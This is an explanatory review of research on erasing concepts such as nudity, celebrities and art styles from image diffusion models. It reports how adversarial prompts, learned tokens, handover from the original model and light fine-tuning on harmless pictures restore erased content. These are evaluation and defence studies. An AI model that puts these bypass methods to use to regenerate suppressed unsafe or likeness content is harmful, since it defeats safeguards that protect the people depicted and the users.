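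Further training made the generator worse. Its FID fluctuated and rose, and its unlearning accuracy fell slightly from its peak. Full SFD kept improving on both measures and ended with better results.

These results don't prove that distilling first causes the decline, because the two-stage runs also used a forgetting weight 100 times as large and no moving average of the generator's weights. Chen and colleagues didn't test those changes separately. Leonov and colleagues also found that forgetting was less complete when it came after distillation. When they started from a distilled EDM generator, 2.69 percent of its images were still classified as automobiles and 2.60 percent as trucks, compared with 1.11 and 1.25 percent when they distilled and removed the classes together. The FID was nearly the same. But their second-stage learning rate was a tenth of the usual one, which could also explain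 the difference.

Because of the decline, it is important to stop training at the right moment. Chen and colleagues could find a good stopping point because they had real photographs for computing FID and a classifier that recognized airplanes. The training itself needs no images, but an engineer who had none would have to choose the stopping point another way.

### Guidance and the choice of divergence

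Guidance during training had opposite effects on FID for the two datasets. On CIFAR-10 it raised FID from 5.35 to 7.27 and left unlearning accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.62 percent. On STL-10 it lowered FID from 18.82 to 15.32 and raised unlearning accuracy from 99.02 to 99.64 percent.

Guidance helped more on STL-10 than on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the STL-10 teacher was trained on far fewer photographs and produces less convincing images, which leaves more for guidance to correct. Chen and colleagues speculate instead that guidance helps less when classes resemble one another, as automobiles and trucks do in CIFAR-10. That explanation seems less likely, because STL-10 also contains cars and trucks and shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. Guidance raised precision on STL-10 but lowered recall, so some of the improvement came with a loss of variety.

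The choice of divergence affected image quality more than forgetting. SFD-KL, the variant that uses the KL divergence, reached an unlearning accuracy of 99.53 percent on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the Fisher version. Its FID was 6.99, compared with 5.35 for the Fisher version, and its recall was 0.502, compared with 0.547.

### Two celebrities

Chen and colleagues removed Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie from Stable Diffusion in separate runs, then generated 1,000 images for each actor from 50 prompts. They used the GCD celebrity detector to measure the share of images with no face and the average probability it assigned to the actor in images with a face.

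| Model | Pitt: detected (%) | Jolie: detected (%) | Pitt: no face (%) | Jolie: no face (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 60.6 | 73.8 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.47 | 3.29 | 14.1 | 11.9 |
| ESD-x | 2.01 | 3.35 | 34.7 | 32.6 |
| Selective Amnesia | 7.52 | 7.74 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| SFD, two-stage | 2.5 | 1.06 | 1.76 | 1.92 |

SFD did best for Jolie, but two other methods had lower detection rates for Pitt: 0.47 percent for Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.01 percent for ESD-x, compared with 2.5 percent for SFD. However, anyone running the model can switch off Safe Latent Diffusion, and ESD-x produced no face in about a third of its images. The detection average excludes those images. SFD produced a face in nearly all of its images, more often than the original model did.

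That last result may have little to do with forgetting. The table has no row for plain SiD-LSG, SFD's starting point, so it doesn't separate the effect of forgetting from that of distillation. SiD-LSG may already have drawn more faces than Stable Diffusion, with less accurate likenesses. But poor likenesses alone probably don't explain the drop in Pitt's detection from 60.6 to 2.5 percent.

Chen and colleagues report no scores for other famous people, so their measurements don't show whether removing Brad Pitt also made the model worse at generating others, such as George Clooney.

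### Nudity, with a control

The nudity experiment includes plain SiD-LSG. Chen and colleagues generated ten images for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and checked them with NudeNet and with Q16, which detects inappropriate images more generally. They report the share of images flagged and a prompt-level rate.

| Model | Images flagged (%) | CLIP score, ×100 | Prompt-level rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
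| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 28.54 | 31.93 | 86.6 |
| SiD-LSG | 26.86 | 31.23 | 88.12 |
| SiD-LSG with a negative prompt | 20.97 | 31.22 | 81.64 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 14.10 | 30.77 | 71.73 |
| ESD-u | 16.94 | 30.15 | 69.68 |
| SFD, two-stage | 11.03 | 30.25 | 66.90 |

The share of flagged images was 17.5 percentage points lower for SFD than for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Plain distillation accounts for 1.7 points of that reduction and the forgetting stage for the other 15.8. The split is approximate because SiD-LSG, the plain distillation model, learned from version 1.5, but it is good evidence that the forgetting loss causes most of the reduction.

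Distillation alone slightly raised the prompt-level rate. This is consistent with *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, in which Patel, Fang and colleagues warn that few-step distilled models inherit unsafe abilities from their teachers and sometimes amplify them.

SFD's images also matched their prompts somewhat less well. The CLIP score fell by 0.70 with distillation and by another 0.98 with forgetting, which left it about equal to ESD-u's and below Safe Latent Diffusion's.

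The remaining 11 percent may not all be nudity, because I2P also covers other kinds of inappropriate content, which Chen and colleagues did not train SFD to avoid. The drop was sharper in a separate count of exposed body parts, where NudeNet detected 809 in the original model's images and 61 in SFD's. For the explicit classes, breasts and genitalia, the count fell from 345 to 18, compared with 34 for ESD-u and 64 for Safe Latent Diffusion. Detections of male genitalia rose from 6 to 7, but with so few cases and several known false alarms, the increase may not be meaningful. This count has no result for SiD-LSG either.

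### Attacks through the prompt

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues tested whether an attack could make the model generate nudity again after erasure. They ran UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for prompts that defeat an erasure, on 142 prompts from I2P, and counted an attack as successful when NudeNet detected nudity in the resulting image.

| Model | Success without an attack (%) | Success under attack (%) |
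|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20.42 | 76.05 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 33.10 | 82.39 |
| AdvUnlearn, image network | – | 64.79 |
| AdvUnlearn, text encoder | 7.75 | 21.13 |
| SFD | 7.04 | 55.63 |
| SFD with AdvUnlearn's text encoder | 0.70 | 7.04 |

SFD produced nudity for 10 of the 142 prompts before the attack and for 79, more than half, after it. The generator had clearly kept the ability to draw nudity, so SFD had suppressed the concept rather than removed it. Chen and colleagues nevertheless take the result as a sign of inherent robustness, and SFD did beat the other methods that change only the image network.

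AdvUnlearn trains a model against hostile prompts. When applied to the text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into numbers, it protected better than SFD did. Combining the two cut successful attacks to 10 of 142, a large practical gain. But the new text encoder changes what the image generator receives, not the generator's weights, so a user who restored the old encoder would lose the added protection.

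### Evidence from other researchers

No independent group appears to have published a rerun of SFD by late 2026. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, 2025) tests seven erasure methods on sexual and other unsafe content, and the *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard* implements twelve, but neither includes SFD. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) runs class forgetting with DDPM on CIFAR-10, where SFD would have been an obvious comparison, but compares its method only with Selective Amnesia, ESD, SalUn and one other. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (Choi, An and colleagues) calls unlearning for one-step generators "entirely unexplored", although SFD had appeared well before.

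*Adaptive-λ SISS in Machine Unlearning for DDPM & VAE* (Dini and Jafari, 2025) proposes extending SFD so that the forget class moves toward a mixture of all the retained classes. Its experiments, on handwritten digits and pictures of trousers, test a different method.

The closest thing to an outside comparison comes from Leonov and colleagues, whose method needs example images of the concept to remove but no labels or replacement concept. The fake score network trains on a mix of the generator's images and these forget images, and the generator is trained so that the mix matches the teacher's full distribution. If the concept is airplanes, for example, the forget images already supply them, so the generator only has to produce the rest.

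For airplanes on CIFAR-10, they report an FID of 3.54, with 0.58 percent of images still classified as airplanes. They call this comparable to SFD, for which they quote an FID of about 3.1 and 0.36 percent. But the two SFD figures seem to come from different models. The 0.36 percent matches the DDPM student, which had an unlearning accuracy of 99.64 percent and an FID of 5.35. The FID of about 3.1 is from the EDM student, for which Chen and colleagues give no unlearning accuracy.

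The percentages are also taken from different sets of images. SFD's is a percentage of the images generated for the label "airplane". Leonov and colleagues' generator takes no labels, so their percentage is of all its images, about a tenth of which would be airplanes without unlearning. Their classifier mislabels 5.6 percent of real test photographs, an average of 0.56 percent for each of the ten labels. Most of their 0.58 percent could therefore be birds or ships mislabeled as airplanes, so it is unclear from these figures which method forgets more.

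### What remains untested

Chen and colleagues removed only one class from each small dataset, and their tables don't include the spread across repeated runs. The choice of class affects the result. When Leonov and colleagues removed each CIFAR-10 class in turn from EDM, the share of images still assigned to the removed class ranged from 0.53 percent for frogs to 1.11 percent for cats. Airplanes were among the easier classes to remove, so SFD's result for them may overstate how well it removes other classes.

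Chen and colleagues used the actors' names in the celebrity prompts and ran no attack test for either actor. A misspelled name or a film title might still produce Brad Pitt's face. They also never fine-tuned an SFD model after erasure to see how quickly the forgotten concept came back. That is the most important missing experiment, because both trainable networks start with the teacher's weights.

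## October 2024 onward: erased concepts that return after ordinary fine-tuning

People who download an image model often train it a little further on their own pictures to teach it a pet, a product or a drawing style. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) showed that this ordinary fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept even when none of the new pictures contain it, an effect they called concept resurgence. They posted the paper in October 2024, and the figures below come from their September 2025 revision.

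### Seven methods, then a thousand steps of fine-tuning

The main experiments apply seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD and SDD fine-tune the model toward scores it already computes for other prompts. UCE uses an explicit formula to rewrite the cross-attention weights, so that a celebrity's name has the same effect as a broader term such as "a celebrity". MACE combines such a formula with fine-tuning. SalUn and SHS find the weights that matter most for the concept, then fine-tune those. EraseDiff treats forgetting and retaining as two nested optimization problems.

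For the celebrity task, the researchers erased 100 celebrities at once. They then fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities, including Elizabeth Taylor and Jimmy Carter, and used the GCD detector to count how often prompts naming the erased celebrities produced pictures of them. For the object task, they erased automobiles, ships and birds, and fine-tuned on a few dozen pictures of things such as trout, roses and lobsters. The unsafe-content task covered hate, self-harm, violence and harassment, and its fine-tuning pictures came from I2P prompts that the Q16 detector had never flagged.

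Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the existing weights and trains small add-on matrices. For UCE, the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector found the erased content.

| Method | Celebrities: before | after | Objects: before | after | Unsafe: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 | 54.7 | 84.0 |
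| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 | – | – |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 64.9 | 67.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 | 40.3 | 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 | 84.0 | 87.2 |

ESD's erasure of celebrities and objects was almost completely undone after fine-tuning. Some of the other high numbers are weaker evidence of resurgence because the concepts had not been properly erased to begin with. Before any fine-tuning, models erased with SDD still produced more than half of the celebrities, and those erased with SalUn still produced most of the objects. SDD has no result for unsafe content because erasure left the model unable to generate images of anything, including retained concepts.

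MACE and UCE held up best. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe MACE as showing modest resurgence on all four tasks, but its object rate fell slightly. UCE's result for celebrities is impressive because the rate started near zero and stayed there. Its stability on unsafe content means much less, because 64.9 percent of the images were already unsafe after erasure.

The fourth task was to erase Iron Man and then fine-tune on nine other fictional characters. Iron Man came back less often, in 10 percent of images for ESD and 37 percent for EraseDiff. On celebrities, Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave similar results to version 1.4, and fine-tuning raised the rate from 29.1 to 92.9 percent for ESD and from 0.2 to 0.4 percent for UCE.

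Erased concepts can return after little fine-tuning. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 steps of fine-tuning raised the detection rate to 12 percent, and 1,000 steps on only 50 images raised it to 16 percent. For ESD, resurgence also grew sharply with the number of concepts erased at once, but the other six methods showed no such trend.

After fine-tuning, an erased concept can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. In one case, a model from which MACE had erased automobiles produced an automobile for the prompt "A photo of an airplane". Suriyakumar and colleagues counted such cases over 2,000 prompts for retained objects. The highest rate was 0.77 percent, for SDD with five erased objects, and SalUn, SHS and EraseDiff had none. These cases are rare, but a prompt filter wouldn't catch them because the prompts are harmless.

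The celebrity experiment is harder to interpret because its fine-tuning pictures were generated images, not photographs. If the original Stable Diffusion made them, training on them may have pulled the erased model back toward the original, in addition to any effect fine-tuning on real pictures would have had.

### Pokémon, Naruto and other harmless pictures

Other groups found the same effect with training images from other sources, so generated images can't be the whole explanation. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) has the same lead author as the SDD paper. The researchers erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned it on three sets of anime-style pictures. They checked by hand that none of the pictures showed exposed body parts.

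The original model produced exposed body parts in 56.5 percent of test images. ESD cut this to 11.5 percent, but the rate rose to 17.8 percent after fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures and 24.3 percent after fine-tuning on Naruto pictures. SDD cut it to 4.3 percent, and the same fine-tuning raised it to 14.8 and 21.8 percent. Both methods came close to 40 percent after fine-tuning on pictures from Danbooru, an anime site chosen because its pictures lie near the border between safe and unsafe. The erased concept returned only partly, and it returned more when the new pictures were closer to it.

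During fine-tuning on Pokémon, a model erased with ESD began producing more unsafe images well before its pictures started to look like Pokémon. Kim and colleagues suggest that the weights first move back toward the original model and only then take on the new style. They also subtracted the LoRA matrices learned during fine-tuning from the original, unerased model, which partly suppressed nudity even when the prompt asked for it. The matrices apparently encoded something close to the reverse of the erasure, along with the anime style.

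In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025), a safety edit faded just as the Naruto style became prominent, but this order of events may not be general because the paper follows one edit using one prompt. The paper also recommends UCE for edits that should survive fine-tuning, in line with the celebrity results. George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, also report that erased concepts return after fine-tuning on unrelated prompts. They fine-tuned each model on ten concepts in turn, some related to the erased one.

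### A linear model of the return

Suriyakumar and colleagues tried to explain resurgence with a model simple enough for proofs. Its noise prediction is a matrix W multiplied by the noisy image z = a·x + σ·ε, and fine-tuning minimizes

loss = E‖W·z − ε‖²

The erased concept occupies a subspace C, a set of directions in the space of images. The projection P_C keeps only the part of a vector that lies in C. Perfect erasure means P_C·W = 0, so the network predicts no noise in C. The gradients from fine-tuning span a second subspace, S.

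The first result is a lower bound on how much of the gradient falls in the forgotten directions:

‖P_C·∇loss‖ ≥ 2σ·√γ

Here γ measures the overlap between S and C, from 0 if they are perpendicular to 1 if S lies entirely inside C. Two subspaces in a space with many thousands of dimensions are unlikely to be exactly perpendicular, so Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some resurgence is inevitable.

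The second result concerns how far the weights move. The proof considers the best single step along the part of the gradient that lies in C, and shows that its size is at least

σ·√γ / (a²·λ + σ²)

where λ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning images in any forgotten direction. (The main text has an extra factor of 2, which the proof doesn't support.) The denominator is half the largest curvature of the loss in those directions. Where the curvature is low, the loss is a shallow valley, and a small gradient can send the weights a long way. Suppose that a² + σ² = 1, as in the paper, and σ = 0.1. The bound is then about 5·√γ for λ = 0.01 but only 0.1·√γ for λ = 1, so directions in which the new images barely vary can move fifty times as far.

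The bounds don't quite establish that any overlap is enough. The paper defines γ as a smallest eigenvalue, so it reflects the direction in S that overlaps least with the concept. If a single fine-tuning direction is perpendicular to the concept, γ and both bounds are zero, however strongly the other directions overlap.

The gradient of the loss is 2·(W·E[z·zᵀ] − σ·I), where I is the identity matrix. Perfect erasure makes the first term zero in the forgotten directions, which leaves −2σ·P_C. This remainder is never zero, because the added noise points in every direction and the network is trained to predict all of it. In this model, fine-tuning therefore always moves the weights somewhat in the forgotten directions, even with no overlap between the images.

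But movement in those directions needn't restore the concept. Take a single forgotten direction with a = σ = 1, in which the images varied around zero with variance 1 before erasure. The original weight was 1/2, and erasure set it to 0. Fine-tuning on images with variance s² in that direction moves it to 1/(s² + 1). If the new images vary as much as the old ones did, the weight returns to 1/2 and the old variation returns with it. If they don't vary in that direction at all, the weight moves twice as far, to 1, but the concept doesn't return because the model treats everything in that direction as noise to remove.

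Erasure is also unstable in real networks, because the ordinary denoising loss has no term that preserves it and training on new pictures changes weights that the erased concept also uses. The curvature argument is more speculative, since a deep network's loss is not a simple quadratic.

The linear model also has no prompts, so it cannot represent the link between a name and a face. In the model, erasure leaves nothing behind in the forgotten directions, so anything that reappears there must come from the fine-tuning images. This doesn't fit the celebrity experiment, in which fine-tuning on pictures of ten people brought back the faces of many others.

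### Did the knowledge stay, or did the model relearn it?

For celebrities, the experiment nearly settles whether the erased concept was still in the weights. Pictures of Elizabeth Taylor contain no information about what Jennifer Aniston looks like. If an erased model produces a recognisable Aniston after fine-tuning only on pictures of other people, most of the details of her face must already have been in its weights, and fine-tuning can at most have reconnected them to her name.

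Nudity is a harder case because harmless pictures of people share some of its visual elements. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) gives the example of "skin", a retained concept that helps a model relearn nudity. Quick relearning could therefore explain part of the return that Kim and colleagues measured, although their subtraction experiment suggests that fine-tuning was also undoing the erasure.

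Fine-tuning on the erased concept itself should bring it back whether the concept was removed or only suppressed. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that light fine-tuning of this kind restores objects erased with ESD or UCE, and takes this as evidence that the underlying ability had survived. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports a faster return. After 100 steps of LoRA training on pictures in Van Gogh's style, with one picture per step, a detector missed the style in at most 18.5 percent of images from models erased with ESD, UCE and two other methods. Stable Diffusion can also learn new styles quickly, so this speed is only weak evidence that the style had survived. The result does show that UCE's resistance to unrelated fine-tuning isn't evidence of removal, because the style returned easily when the model was trained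 on it.

A control model trained without the concept from the start, then given exactly the same fine-tuning as the erased model, would separate the two readings. If the concept appears in both at the same rate, the models are learning it from the new data, but if it appears sooner or more strongly in the erased model, some of it had survived erasure.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, ran this control on image classifiers that had to forget particular training examples. After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten examples was around 50 percent. Fine-tuning on the retained examples alone raised it to nearly 100 percent. A model retrained without the forgotten examples stayed at 50 percent after the same fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that unlearned models, at least classifiers, retain knowledge of the examples they were meant to forget.

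Studies of network internals support these findings. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) uses networks small enough to read directly and finds that fine-tuning on unrelated material moves the weights in almost the opposite direction to erasure. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* attributes much of the apparent success of unlearning methods to a mismatch between a network's last-layer features and its classifier. Such a mismatch is presumably easy to repair.

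Relearning speed can be misleading even with a control. Lee and colleagues compared language models with an oracle that had never seen the forbidden material. They repeated each relearning attack at several learning rates and reported the most successful one. With only one rate, an erased model might look safe because that rate was badly chosen.

A concept that is slow to relearn may have been suppressed rather than removed. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trains networks on an artificial grammar, removes some of its rules by further training, and then teaches the rules again. Relearning the simplest rules took longer than teaching them to a fresh network, because training first had to undo the suppression. Relearning also took longer when the removal stage had lasted longer.

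For Stable Diffusion, the full control would require retraining the model, which would take the roughly 150,000 GPU-hours mentioned earlier. A test that needs less compute would be to pick an obscure painter whose style the original model cannot imitate, and compare how fast the original model learns that style with how fast the erased model relearns Van Gogh's. Some styles are easier to learn than others, so the comparison would be imperfect, but averaging over several painters would help.

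### Making erasure last

The simplest defence is to remove the erasure before fine-tuning and restore it afterwards. Kim and colleagues store it as a separate LoRA module, detach it, fine-tune a second module on the original model, and attach both for use. SDD's rate of exposed body parts then averaged 1.8 percent after fine-tuning on the three anime datasets, compared with 29.1 percent when the second module was trained on top of the first. This method suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but it doesn't protect a model that people can download, because whoever fine-tunes it needs the unerased original and can leave the safety module off.

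Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, instead prepare the weights in advance. Their method, ResAlign, repeatedly simulates fine-tuning during erasure, checks how much harmful ability returns, and adjusts the starting weights to reduce it. Tracking the effect of every simulated step would take too much memory, so they approximate the fine-tuned weights θ′ as those that minimize

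fine-tuning loss(θ′) + ½·‖θ′ − θ‖²

where θ is the starting point. The second term reflects the fact that brief fine-tuning doesn't take the weights far. The table gives the percentage of images in which NudeNet found sexual content, before and after 200 steps on harmless pictures from two collections.

| Model | Before | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 36.0 | – | – |
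| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

AdvUnlearn, which trains against hostile prompts, started with a much lower rate than ESD but had a higher one after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, so resistance to prompt attacks evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to fine-tuning. ResAlign did much better than both, mostly because it varied the fine-tuning it simulated. With one fixed kind of simulated fine-tuning, its rate after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ was 18.3 percent. Varying the simulated datasets lowered it to 3.2 percent.

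Li and colleagues attribute the fragility of other methods to high curvature in the harmful loss, a measure that rises as the model gets better at generating harmful images. When that loss is sharply curved, a small change in the weights can restore a lot of harmful ability. This is compatible with the linear model, which attributes the damage to low curvature in the fine-tuning loss. Low curvature there lets the weights move far, and high curvature in the harmful loss increases the effect of that movement.

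ResAlign's unsafe rate rose when its designers mixed explicit pictures into the fine-tuning data, though it stayed well below that of the other methods. They doubt that complete resistance is possible, because an attacker can always teach the concept as if it were new. A model that had never seen the concept would also fail such a test, so failing it is a poor reason to reject a defence.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) introduces a method meant to slow relearning, but on Stable Diffusion it was about as vulnerable as existing methods when the attacker used the Adam optimizer. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the concept "golf ball", erased with ESD-u, came back after fine-tuning on only 50 images, while ESD-x was about four times as robust. The paper's explanation is that ESD-u stores the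 erasure in the same weights that ordinary fine-tuning changes most directly. If that is right, the choice of weights matters as well as the target score.

### What follows for Score Forgetting Distillation

SFD was not among the seven methods, so these results don't include a resurgence rate for it. They are still a reason to expect some resurgence, because SFD, like ESD and SDD, starts from weights that can generate the concept, and its training never directly rewards losing that ability.

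Other features make the size of the effect hard to guess. SFD's runs on Stable Diffusion last between 12,500 and 37,500 updates, compared with 1,000 for ESD, and may move the weights further from their starting values. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the distance between the original and unlearned weights helps to predict resistance to relearning in classifiers, but nobody has shown that this holds for image generators. Anyone with the weights of SFD and its starting generator could measure the distance in minutes.

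SFD and UCE both redirect a celebrity's name to a broader description, but that similarity is not a reason to expect SFD to be as stable as UCE. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute UCE's stability mainly to its direct edit of the cross-attention weights, which SFD lacks.

Users also can't fine-tune an SFD generator in quite the usual way, because the ordinary denoising loss doesn't suit a one-step generator. Adding a new style would probably require another round of distillation, and a teacher model that hasn't had the concept erased might reintroduce traces of it.

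CIFAR-10 would be a good place to test whether SFD leaves information about an erased class in the generator, because Chen and colleagues already have a model retrained without airplanes. They could distill that model into a one-step generator, fine-tune both it and the SFD generator on the same photographs of the other nine classes, and count the airplanes each produces for the label "airplane". If only the SFD generator began producing airplanes again, information about airplanes must have survived the erasure.

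## 2025: tests of whether a concept is gone or only avoided

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a model that draws an erased concept afterwards may have relearned it. Tests that leave the weights unchanged rule out relearning. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues ran several such tests on seven erasure methods and 13 concepts, generating more than 100,000 images. They released their paper, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, in May 2025 and later presented it at NeurIPS.

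### Avoidance and removal

A model may learn to steer away from a concept when given the forget prompt but keep the ability to draw it, which Lu and colleagues call guidance-based avoidance. Or the concept may become improbable under any prompt, even though the forget prompt still steers the model toward it, which they call destruction-based removal.

Bayes' rule separates the two:

p(x | c_f) ∝ p(x)·p(c_f | x)

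Here p(x) is the unconditional likelihood of image x, and p(c_f | x) is the probability that x fits the forget prompt. Avoidance changes p(c_f | x), while removal lowers p(x) for images that show the concept.

If both concepts are equally common in the toy example, a model that perfectly avoids the forget concept samples from N(0,1) when given the forget prompt, but still samples from N(4,1) half the time when given an empty prompt. A model that has lost the concept samples only from N(0,1) when given an empty prompt. If p(c_f | x) is unchanged, the forget prompt then favours the remaining images most like the lost concept, and their density peaks at x = 2, halfway between the two centres. Given the forget prompt, a model that only avoids the concept should therefore produce whatever its training redirected the prompt to, while one that has lost the concept should produce the closest match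 it can still generate.

Lu and colleagues saw roughly this pattern when they prompted models for the erased concept at successive stages of erasure. Two of the methods they tested are meant to destroy the concept. Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary training loss on pictures of the concept, so the model gets worse at denoising them. Task Vector fine-tunes a copy of the model on the concept and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. With both methods, the concept degraded steadily and turned into a neighbouring one. With ESD, the change was more abrupt and the substitutes were varied, much like images generated from an empty prompt.

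None of the losses in ESD, SDD, Concept Ablation or SFD directly lowers the concept's unconditional likelihood, so any removal would be a side effect. SFD's retain loss also preserves any trace of the concept in the teacher's images for other prompts.

Researchers also haven't settled how far removal should extend to related concepts. Lu and colleagues ask whether a model that has lost Van Gogh's style should also lose Edvard Munch's, and whether that dependence should run in only one direction. Current methods can't control removal that precisely.

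### Bringing the concept back without changing the weights

The other tests check whether an erased model can be made to produce the concept again. Two of them optimise the text input. Textual inversion learns an artificial word from pictures of the concept, and UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack that Chen and colleagues used on SFD, searches for a prompt. In another test, the original model starts an image and the erased model finishes it. For the results in the table, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps. The last column gives a classifier's accuracy on concepts that should have survived, and the other columns give the percentage of images in which the classifier recognised the erased concept.

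| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned word | UnlearnDiffAtk | Finished after 5 steps | Finished after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
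| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

RECE extends UCE by repeatedly looking for text inputs that still produce the concept and erasing those as well. STEREO also trains against such inputs.

With ordinary prompts, all seven methods looked nearly perfect. But a learned word brought the concept back in 71.2 percent of images for UCE, 65.9 percent for ESD-x and 31.8 percent for ESD-u, compared with 0.6 percent for gradient ascent. When the erased model only had to finish an image, the original prompt alone brought the concept back.

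The three methods that resisted the learned word also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Their accuracy on those concepts was 52 to 60 percent, compared with 70 to 75 percent for the other four methods. Most of the damage from gradient ascent must still be concentrated on the erased concept, as it should be in removal. If it had weakened every concept in the same proportion relative to UCE, the learned word would still have worked about half the time. But the harm to other concepts makes gradient ascent hard to recommend.

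RECE's results show how misleading a single test can be. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, it did about as well as gradient ascent, at 7.2 percent against 6.5. With the learned word, it was at 58.2 percent, close to the ESD-x result. RECE presumably protects against the inputs its own procedure finds, but not against others that a different search would find.

STEREO resisted both kinds of optimised input, as well as images that the original model had run for five steps. When the original model ran ten steps instead, the concept appeared in 21.2 percent of STEREO's finished images. The rate for Task Vector was only 6.1 percent, a difference that could not have been predicted from the text-based results, where the two methods had done almost equally well with the learned word.

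Lu and colleagues also blanked out the middle of a picture of the concept and used each model to fill it in. The classifier recognised the concept in 77.7 percent of images from the original model and in 61.7 to 69.1 percent from the erased models, including gradient ascent. These figures are hard to interpret because the blank covered only about a fifth of the picture, and a classifier applied to the whole image could have recognised a church from its surroundings. The CLIP scores, which cover only the filled-in part, were 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 23.9 for ESD-u, with standard deviations of around 3. On this measure, gradient ascent has no clear advantage over ESD-u.

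In another test, Lu and colleagues used a classifier to steer each denoising step toward the concept, and recovered traces of it even from models that had withstood other tests. They conclude that most existing methods avoid the concept rather than remove it, but they say the distinction isn't absolute, and STEREO, Task Vector and MACE behave differently from one test to the next.

### Does the test reveal the concept or supply it?

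Most of these tests give the model some information about the concept. An image that the original model has half finished may already contain much of what the classifier detects.

In the toy example, suppose the student has the exact score of N(0,1) for the forget prompt, so nothing about N(4,1) remains in its response. Samples that start from nearly pure noise end above the threshold of 2 only 2.3 percent of the time. If the original model instead handles the noisiest steps under the forget prompt and passes the sample over at σ = 3, a deterministic sampler that follows the student's score from there ends above 2 in 23 percent of cases. With a handover at σ = 1, the figure is 80 percent. The student fails the test even though the concept is gone, because the remaining steps are too few to undo the original model's effect on the sample.

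Real images need far more detail than a position on a line, so the effect may be smaller. The low rates for gradient ascent and Task Vector also show that a half-finished image isn't always enough to produce the concept. But both methods push the model away from the concept, so they are imperfect substitutes for a model that never learned it. Such a model would also be the right control for the learned word, because the word is learned from pictures of the concept, and a model that had never seen a church might use them to assemble something church-like out of other buildings.

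*TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests an erased model by searching for starting noise from which it will redraw a given picture without a text prompt. As a control, the researchers ran the search on a network with random weights, which had never learned anything. A standard version of the search still "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 48 percent of cases and Taylor Swift's face in 86 percent. Making the search more accurate raised these false positives to 60 and 88 percent.

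The supposed noise was much weaker than real noise and presumably still contained the picture. When Xiang and colleagues required the search to keep roughly the amount of noise diffusion would add, both rates dropped to zero. Every test that starts from a picture of the concept should include such a control. Passing the control is only a minimum requirement, because a random network can't draw anything, while a model retrained without the concept could still combine things it has learned.

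In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) examine and change the network's internal activations, and use better-matched controls. They compare the original model's activations for paired prompts, such as the same scene with a cat and with a dog. They break these activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation using only a few features. They then pick features whose response to the concept weakened after erasure and add a fixed combination of them to the erased model's activations during image generation, without changing the prompt or weights.

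The table gives their average detection rates over 67 pairings of a concept with an erasure method, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| What the researchers changed | Images in which a detector found the concept (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Added features for the erased concept | 40 |
| Added features for a different concept | 4 |
| Added random features of matched strength | 2 |
| Nothing, but used the original model | 89 |

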